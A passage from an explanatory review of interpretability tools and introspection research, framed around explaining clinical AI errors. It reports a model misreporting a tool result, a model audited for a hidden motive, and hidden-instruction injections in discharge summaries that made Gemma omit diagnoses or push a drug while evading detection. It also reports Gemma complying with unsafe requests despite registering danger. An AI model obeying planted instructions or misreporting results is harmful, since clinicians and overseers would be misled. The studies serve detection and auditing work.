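Anthropic published its version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in an activation where a word would normally go and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the text must carry most of the information in the activation.

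Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one,

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where z is the verbalizer's text, R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt and E is an average over many activations and texts. The activations all come from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers scale them to length 1. Training then runs as follows:

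1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stops.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbalizer writes new texts for new activations. Each text earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes the texts with higher rewards more likely.
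4. The reconstructor trains on the same new texts, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in step 2. In early experiments without that step, the text became garbled in some runs even as reconstruction improved.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Step 2 alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. In the toy triage network, the activations (1.5, 0, 1.0) and (0, 1.0, 0.5) each have a squared distance of 0.875 from their average. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, an average squared error of 0.22 would give an FVE of about 0.75.

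That score does not mean that 75 percent of the verbalizer's statements are true, or that the text covers 75 percent of what matters for a diagnosis. If the difference between ketoacidosis and a stomach infection accounts for 1 percent of the variation in a model's activations, a text that leaves out the diagnosis scores only 0.01 lower.

Descriptions can be false even when the score is perfect. If the verbalizer writes "stroke" for the toy patient with thirst and vomiting and "metabolic crisis" for the one with a drooping face, the reconstructor can learn the swapped labels and rebuild both activations exactly. On these grounds, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. The swap is unlikely in practice because step 2 starts the verbalizer off using words in their ordinary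 meanings. But the reward in step 3 does not favour a true statement over a false one that helps the reconstructor just as much.

### Two errors that NLAs helped to explain

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. A clinical system would make a similar error if it guessed a patient's potassium level from the history and then ignored the laboratory result.

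The NLA's texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then looked back to that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem and outcompeted a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The NLA's texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The agreement between two different methods is good evidence that Claude relied on its own answer, but suppressing the "91" features and checking whether Claude then reported 492 would be a stronger test.

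The second error was that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's texts mentioned the language of the coming reply long before Claude switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This case is more convincing than the first because the texts led to a prediction about the training data, which people could check without trusting any interpretability tool.

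### Steering with edited texts

An NLA also allows a direct causal test. Researchers edit the verbalizer's text, let the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and take the difference Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text). They then add it to the model's own activation,

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. If the text captured something the model was using, its behaviour should change to match the edit.

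Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's text at the end of that line suggested that Claude planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to mention a mouse, a house and cheese. Steering worked roughly half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some successful lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

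Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that doesn't mention the desired output. A user asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text. Adding the resulting direction made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did.

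Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction may instead work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that this internal state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. Claude's behaviour in this experiment also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

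Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a more practical test in which an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With an NLA, the agent identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent with other tools alone. The NLA clearly helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

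### How often the texts are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from the NLA's texts and compare them with the passages that produced the activations. Many claims were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the theme of a passage were more reliable than claims about details. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

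Two signs helped separate true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor's error is a weak check on a single claim in a single text.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model tried to pick the true continuation of each passage from ten options, using only the NLA's text. Another checked every claim in the NLA's text against the passage.

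| Model the NLA describes | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The texts therefore carry a lot of information about the passage, even though most of their specific claims are wrong or add things that aren't there. The last column probably overstates how often the texts are false as accounts of the model, because a prediction of what comes next counts as unsupported even if the model was making it. But many of the errors are inventions. For example, one passage gave a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA for Qwen produced three different names in its place.

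Lek and colleagues also repeated the training on three open models. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, they found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, so the trend is uncertain, but neither found that training made the texts more truthful. Unsupported details can improve reconstruction. If the model's activation for a patient resembles its activations for people with diabetes, the word "insulin" may bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, even if the patient's record never mentions insulin.

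A true statement can also fail to increase the reward. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that truthfully contains the word "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor must still give a single answer. If it answers "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the text, the same answer gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the text does not reduce the average error.

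Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA to reward such statements. Its reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" identifies the original as "right". Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards texts for predicting the activation, whether or not they are true.

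### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the activations came from a chatbot told to adopt a certain tone, and the oracle had to identify that tone. In others, it had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review was positive, or predict the words just before or after the text the activations came from.

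The harder tests covered information that was not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues took models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that reads activations. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It answered correctly about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves could answer such questions more than 80 percent of the time.

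Oracles take far less compute to train than NLAs, and an investigator can ask them about a particular disease. But they often guess wrong, and they rarely express doubt because they weren't trained to. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle given activations about thirst and vomiting and the question "Did the model suspect ketoacidosis?" might answer yes because the disease fits the symptoms. An investigator would therefore need to ask the same question about similar patients whose cases the model handled correctly, and about other diseases that fit the symptoms equally well.

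Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA receives no question, so a mention of ketoacidosis in its text is better evidence than one in an oracle's answer.

An oracle's "no" can be equally misleading. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after further training, fail to put into words some concepts that an activation contains. An oracle's failure to mention a diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the model never represented it. A trained probe is a useful second check.

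### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Some explanations make predictions that an experiment can confirm. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on language models, then trained copies of the models to predict the results. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and the trained copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. In another, it had to predict what would happen after the researchers patched in an activation from a different sentence.

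The table shows how often an explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely right.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Patching an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

On both tasks, the trained copy of Qwen did better than a trained model from another family. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although about half of the answers changed. Its low score fits the earlier finding that models often leave hints out of their explanations.

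Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. Part of it may arise simply because a copy of Qwen would tend to give the same answer as the original to the question without the hint. On a third task, describing what activates a feature in Llama-3.1-8B, closely related models did as well as the model itself, scoring about 77 out of 100 compared with 76. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. The advantage on this task seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. These results don't show whether models can report on their own states without special training.

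The labels used as training answers can also be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that a judge model had scored as complete failures. Only about 27 percent were clear mistakes by the explainer, while about 44 percent were due to poor labels in the reference data. An explainer trained on bad labels, such as those that confused heart valves with car repairs, would learn to repeat the errors.

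This approach could help when a long record has too many entries to test one by one, a problem that stated reasons leave open. Suppose a record has 300 entries, and one of them, a brother's reassuring remark, changed the model's advice. If an explainer predicts each entry's effect with 90 percent accuracy, it will probably flag the remark along with about 30 harmless entries. The investigator can then delete those 31 or so entries one at a time, rerunning the model after each deletion, instead of testing all 300. Li and colleagues also insist that in high-stakes settings, people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

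### Tests on clinical text and images

At least two studies have applied NLAs to clinical cases. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether an NLA could reveal tampering. They hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge summaries and gave the summaries to Gemma-3-27B. Some instructions told it to write a cheerful summary without any diagnoses. Others told it to favour two particular drugs, one of them the blood pressure drug nifedipine, while appearing neutral. The instructions appeared as either a hospital style guide or a forged system message.

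The released NLA then described the activation behind every token of Gemma's answer. A judge model checked either these descriptions or the answer itself for signs of tampering, without seeing the patient's record.

| Hidden instruction | Flagged from the NLA's texts | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses (style guide) | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses (forged message) | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
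| Favour a drug (style guide) | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Favour a drug (forged message) | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The judge flagged at most 2 of 50 summaries that contained no hidden instruction. The NLA's texts also did better in all four tests with instructions hidden in medical images. These results are impressive given how many false details the same NLA produces, and they fit the finding that themes, such as "reassuring language throughout", are more reliable than details.

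A judge reading only the answers was at a disadvantage, though, because it could not tell that a summary omitted a kidney cancer without seeing the record. Hauke and colleagues withheld the record because hidden instructions in it could also mislead the judge. A clinician with the record would probably catch many of the omissions. The NLA also missed most cases of the most effective attack on the discharge summaries, a forged message that made Gemma recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases. The judge flagged only 7 of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged 6 of 50 such cases, the same number as without tampering.

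In a second experiment, Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 20 clearly unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data. Gemma refused 14 and complied with 6. The NLA's texts expressed concern while Gemma was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, but did so for none of 20 harmless requests. They expressed similar concern for the requests it carried out. If the texts are accurate, Gemma represented the danger and complied anyway, which resembles a triage model that represents an emergency and still advises waiting.

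In the other study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B to their 60 triage vignettes. Two judge models classified the topic of each text the NLA produced. While Gemma was processing the patient's description, the texts were mainly about the medical content in all 60 cases. At the last token before Gemma chose a lettered option, they were always mainly about the multiple-choice format, with the medical content secondary.

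This agrees with their probe, which found a weaker sign of emergencies at that token. But the NLA learned its style from summaries that had to describe the end of the passage, which here was the answer options. Its texts would probably have shifted towards the format whether or not the medical information had faded. At the letter B in the list of options, 52 of the 60 texts left out the medical content altogether, but at the letter C, a few words later, only 3 did. The patient was the same, and Gemma could still use the description. The absence of medical content from a text at one token is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost track of the illness.

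Neither study compared the texts for missed and correct diagnoses, or had clinicians check the texts' medical details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) aims to reduce invented details and includes clinical notes among its materials. Each note becomes one sentence with the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one key finding, so it is easy to see which of these a description gets wrong.

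### A false detail in a report on a patient

Suppose a triage model has told the patient with ketoacidosis to wait, and an NLA produces this text: "Message about thirst and vomiting. Ate at a restaurant last night. Mild stomach illness. Advice to rest and see a doctor if no better." The restaurant is not in the patient's record.

An investigator can easily spot the mismatch but won't know what caused it. The verbalizer may have added the restaurant because restaurant meals and vomiting often occur together in text. Or the model may have represented food poisoning, in which case the false detail is the most important part of the report because it could explain the advice. Deleting every claim the record does not support would remove both the verbalizer's inventions and any evidence of the model's own mistake.

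"Mild stomach illness" is harder to check because it is a claim about how the model interpreted the symptoms, which the record doesn't show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only about the input text, so the error rate for claims about the model's interpretation is unknown.

Some invented numbers show how much such a claim might be worth. Say the investigator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model settled on a stomach illness. The verbalizer mentions one in 70 percent of the cases where the model did so and in 35 percent of the cases where it did not. After reading the text, the probability is

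0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.33.

The explanation is more likely given the text, but still probably wrong. The 35 percent matters most, and the investigator could estimate it roughly by running the NLA on similar patients whom the model correctly sent to the emergency department. If the NLA mentions stomach illness just as often for them, the mention does not help explain the miss. Finding the same mention at neighbouring tokens would not confirm the explanation, because a verbalizer that associates vomiting with restaurants may do so at every token.

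False details could also harm patients directly. A made-up penicillin allergy, copied from an error report into the patient's chart, could lead a doctor to choose a worse antibiotic. A hospital that believed the restaurant story might change how its system handles food poisoning and leave the real fault unfixed. To test the story first, the hospital could add "I have eaten nothing since yesterday" to the patient's message and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the restaurant was probably not the reason for it.

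An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 2,000-token record would produce about a million tokens of text, and most of its specific claims could be unsupported. An investigator would have to choose a few tokens to examine, such as those for the vomiting, the fast breathing and the start of the advice, and might miss the one where the error arose.

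## Tests of whether models can observe their own states

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, although they readily name some. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and they tended to choose the one furthest to the right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions with plausible theories about why anyone would make that choice. Outsiders who only hear about the situation often give the same reasons.

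When asked why it told the patient with ketoacidosis to wait, a language model could answer in the same way, by rereading the record and its advice and writing what would usually explain such advice. A doctor or a different model could do that too, so the model's own answer is worth more than theirs only if it draws on information that isn't in the text. Hint tests show that models often leave a cause out of their explanations, but not whether they could have observed it. To test that, researchers plant a known state inside a model and ask the model about it. They usually don't train the model for this task, though they do train translators of activations.

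### Concept injection

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several Claude models in five steps:

1. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activation just before the reply.
2. He subtracted the average activation for other words, which left a direction v for the concept of bread.
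3. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.
4. In the injection trials, he added the direction to the model's activations, h′ = h + αv, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In the control trials, he added nothing.
5. Another model judged the replies. A success had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that the model could not simply notice what it had just written.

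Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

A correct report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial was weak evidence against one. Suppose half the trials contain an injection and all the failures are denials. After a denial, the probability of an injection is still

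0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44.

Lindsey had also told the model what to look for. When the question was only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Someone investigating a clinical error usually can't tell the model what kind of disturbance to expect.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. Suppose a triage model explains its advice to the asthma patient by writing, "Her brother's remark made me treat the attack as less severe."

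- Accuracy: the report is true. The remark did lower the model's internal estimate of the danger.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes. If the remark had not lowered the estimate, the model would not have reported that it did.
- Internality: this dependence runs through the model's activations, not through text it has already written. A model that reads its own advice to wait and infers that it must have seen little danger does not meet this condition.
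- Metacognitive representation: the model represents a fact about its own state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

Concept injection tests the first three conditions fairly directly, because the researcher knows which state was injected and can remove it, but it tests the fourth only indirectly. Answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts requires more than a tendency to say "bread", but Lindsey acknowledges that he did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

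Another of his experiments more closely resembles questioning a model about a mistake. He showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically called it an accident. Claude apologised less often if he had injected the "bread" direction while it was processing the sentence. In one example it claimed that it had meant the word, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the direction after the forced reply did not have this effect.

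Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the transcript. An investigator would want this kind of access, but it also made Claude accept an error that the researcher had caused, and the reason Claude gave was false.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The percentages below exclude incoherent replies.

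| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Concept named correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things that had little to do with the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people get a real signal that something is unusual but invent a story about its content.

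A further test partly supports them. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but named the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Many correct answers had probably come from the injection pushing Qwen to say the word. For injections in the earlier layers they tested, however, correct mentions did not fall significantly, so Qwen may have had some access to the content.

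The absence of false alarms also makes detection look more specific than it was. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. Injections made it claim other odd experiences too, but less often than they made it report an injected thought.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to content. The researchers injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model detected 0.3 percent of the injections by default and 39.9 percent after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. With this kind of prompting, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. That is about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂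 9) that perfect identification would carry if the concepts were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the right word more likely without the model recognising anything.

When a clinical AI system makes an error, it matters whether the model can identify the cause or only detect that something unusual happened. Detection alone might help a hospital choose which cases to review. If the model also had to name a cause, its default wrong answer would be a common, plausible one, such as an atypical presentation, and a doctor would have no obvious grounds for rejecting it.

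### The privileged-access objection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using the input alone. They applied this standard to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who measured a model's activations along some direction for a set of sentences and labelled each sentence according to the measurement. Ji-An and colleagues then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

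Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In a related version of the task, which used a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The model had probably learned from the text which sentences went with which label, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of whether models can report conflicts between memorised information and information in the prompt.

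Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the model detects. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept.

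Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials as well. That could be partly because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But when Singh and colleagues also let the models answer that the text had been manipulated, they still failed to distinguish this from an injected thought. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. So if a clinical model reports that its processing of a case was disturbed, the cause might only be a strangely worded record.

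Singh and colleagues also doubt that detection shows self-monitoring. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but few people would call that introspection. This dispute matters less for explaining errors than for philosophy. A hospital could use a simple alarm if it were reliable, but it would need to know which disturbances set the alarm off, and the trials with odd prompts suggest that too many do.

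### How the reports arise inside a model

Newer studies have looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B answers "no" by default when asked whether it detects an injected concept. Certain features in its later layers promote that answer, and an injected concept activates many features in earlier layers that suppress those later features. Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the model than detecting it does, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

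A model's default denial of internal states can hide what it is able to report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training the model to refuse had apparently also trained it to deny having internal states. A clinical model's statement that nothing unusual influenced its advice may also be a result of such training.

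In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues replied to the objection that models merely detect anomalies. They argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Their task also requires the model to locate the anomaly. The model sees ten labelled words, the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own text as evidence.

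Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the position of the injected concept in 44 to 66 percent of injection trials, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of control trials. These rates are higher than for concepts in general because the trials used concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials. Writing the concept's word into the text instead of injecting it did not produce accurate answers, and neither did injecting random directions of the same size.

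Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One group controls whether the model reports a position at all, and the other helps select the position. To separate these roles, they took the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the second group's from a run with an injection elsewhere. The models named the second group's position in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the first group's in 3 to 5 percent. When the first group acted as it would without an injection, the models often answered "none" even though the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore hold information about a change without reporting it.

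Macar and colleagues found that MLP layers mattered most and attention heads hardly at all. The two results are compatible, because a model must move information between tokens to report a position but not to report whether anything changed. They suggest, though, that success at one introspective task is weak evidence of success at another.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) examined how hard it is to locate an injection. The researchers altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences by adding a direction four times the size of a typical activation, then compared the model's answer with a linear probe's.

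| | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model, injection a few layers later | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Probes located strong injections more often than chance, even in networks with random weights. An injection therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But their results make it risky to infer that a model that correctly reports injections could also explain a diagnosis, where no such clear signal has been added.

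### The small part of a model's activity that it can report

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of which internal representations a model can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by improving the logit lens, which works badly in early layers. The new version, the Jacobian lens, first translates the activation into the form that the final layer uses. For layer ℓ, the translation is

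J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

the average effect that a small change in the activation at token t has on the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged over a thousand varied prompts, so the lens picks out what the model is generally ready to say, not what it happens to say in one context. It then applies the output step to the translated activation, J_ℓ h_ℓ, and so scores every token in the vocabulary.

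Each token thus has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for combinations of a few of these directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

The small part of Claude's representations that lies inside the J-space had most of the influence on what Claude reported. In one experiment, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split each item's representation into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for another item's, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5 percent of trials,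 and in none once the researchers kept the new item from re-entering the J-space.

Claude also used information that the J-space did not control. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. A triage model might similarly name a reason that had no effect on its advice, while the real cause worked through activity it could not report.

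Asking a model about information outside its J-space can sometimes bring that information in. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered correctly. A direct question about a patient's breathing might likewise bring a finding into the J-space. But this would not show that the finding was in the J-space when the model gave its advice, or that it influenced the advice.

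In one example, a user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While Claude was reading the message, the lens returned "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it returned "safely", "safe" and "maximum". If a triage model advised waiting after similar readings, an investigator would have some evidence that the model had detected the danger, without having to ask it. However, this lens, like the logit lens, can miss words that span several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an incomplete picture of what a model can report.

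### Why a model underweighted a finding

An injected concept adds something to the activations, but a finding that had too little effect on the advice may leave nothing unusual there to notice. In the toy triage network, the patient with thirst and vomiting has the activation (1.5, 0, 1.0), which is normal for those symptoms. The error arises because the last step gives the two active units weights of only 0.2 and 0.1. A network that could report all its activations still could not report this cause, because it is in the weights.

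Saying that something caused an error is also a claim about what would have happened without it. The model might correctly report that it had registered both the signs of a severe asthma attack and the brother's remark, but this would not show that it would have sent the patient to the emergency department without the remark. To determine that, the model would have to predict its own answer to a record that left the remark out. Li and colleagues trained copies of models to make this kind of prediction. Without such training, the model may rely on a plausible theory of what sways people.

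When and where someone asks the model about an error also matters. In the same conversation, the model's attention heads can still use the activations it computed from the patient's record. If a hospital pastes the transcript into a new conversation under a heading such as "Explain this error", the model recomputes those activations in a different context, and they may differ. A newer version of the model never computed the original activations.

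The closest evidence on whether models can report how they weigh different factors comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights quite accurately, and they could not have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. But as Singh and colleagues note, the models may have been recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing their decisions as they made them. A model relying on such facts might correctly report that it usually gives too little weight to breathing rate, but be wrong about why it made an error with a particular patient.

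### What a clinical introspection test would need

A clinical test would have to start with errors whose causes researchers had already established by experiment. It would also need similar cases in which the obvious suspect was innocent. Suppose a model wrongly tells 100 asthma patients to wait, and all their records contain a relative's reassuring remark. Experiments show that the remark was decisive for 50 of them and made no difference for the other 50. Researchers then ask the model, and another model that sees only the transcripts, whether the remark caused each error. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

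| Who explains the errors | Blames the remark when it was decisive | Blames the remark when it made no difference | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made them | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 55% |
| Another model reading the transcripts | 39 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 55% |

The model identifies 80 percent of the decisive remarks, but it wrongly flags harmless ones at nearly the same rate and does no better than an outsider. Even a clear advantage over the outsider would need careful interpretation, because a model may predict its own answers well without observing how it reached them.

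A stronger design would keep the text identical and vary only the cause of the error. Following Plunkett and colleagues, researchers could train several copies of a triage model to give different random weights to breathing rate, fever and relatives' remarks. They would select records on which two copies gave the same wrong advice for different reasons, then ask each copy why it gave that advice. Someone who read only the record and the advice could do no better than chance at telling the copies apart.

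To rule out stored self-knowledge, the researchers could then change the cause in a single run. For example, they could lower one copy's representation of fast breathing to a level seen in real patients with milder attacks, while leaving the record unchanged. If this produced the error, the copy should attribute it to the weak representation of the breathing if it can observe its own states, even though its weights have not changed. The test would also need runs with equally large but irrelevant changes, because a model that only detects disturbances might give the same explanation in those runs.

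Researchers would need to vary the wording of the questions, because a single document changed the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues so much. They should also let the model answer that it doesn't know, and count how often it does so when the cause is recoverable. Finally, they should compare the model's own account with a probe trained on the same activations. If the probe identified the cause more reliably, as a probe did when locating injections in OLMo, the hospital would do better to use the probe.

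## Studies of people who judge AI explanations

Someone has to decide whether to believe an explanation of a clinical error, whether it comes from the model's own text, a probe or a trained translator of activations. Researchers have run dozens of studies of how people respond to AI explanations of medical advice, most of them designed to test whether the explanations helped people reach a better diagnosis. Auditors need to be able to tell a true explanation of the model from a false one, which is a different ability.

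### Using an explanation and checking it

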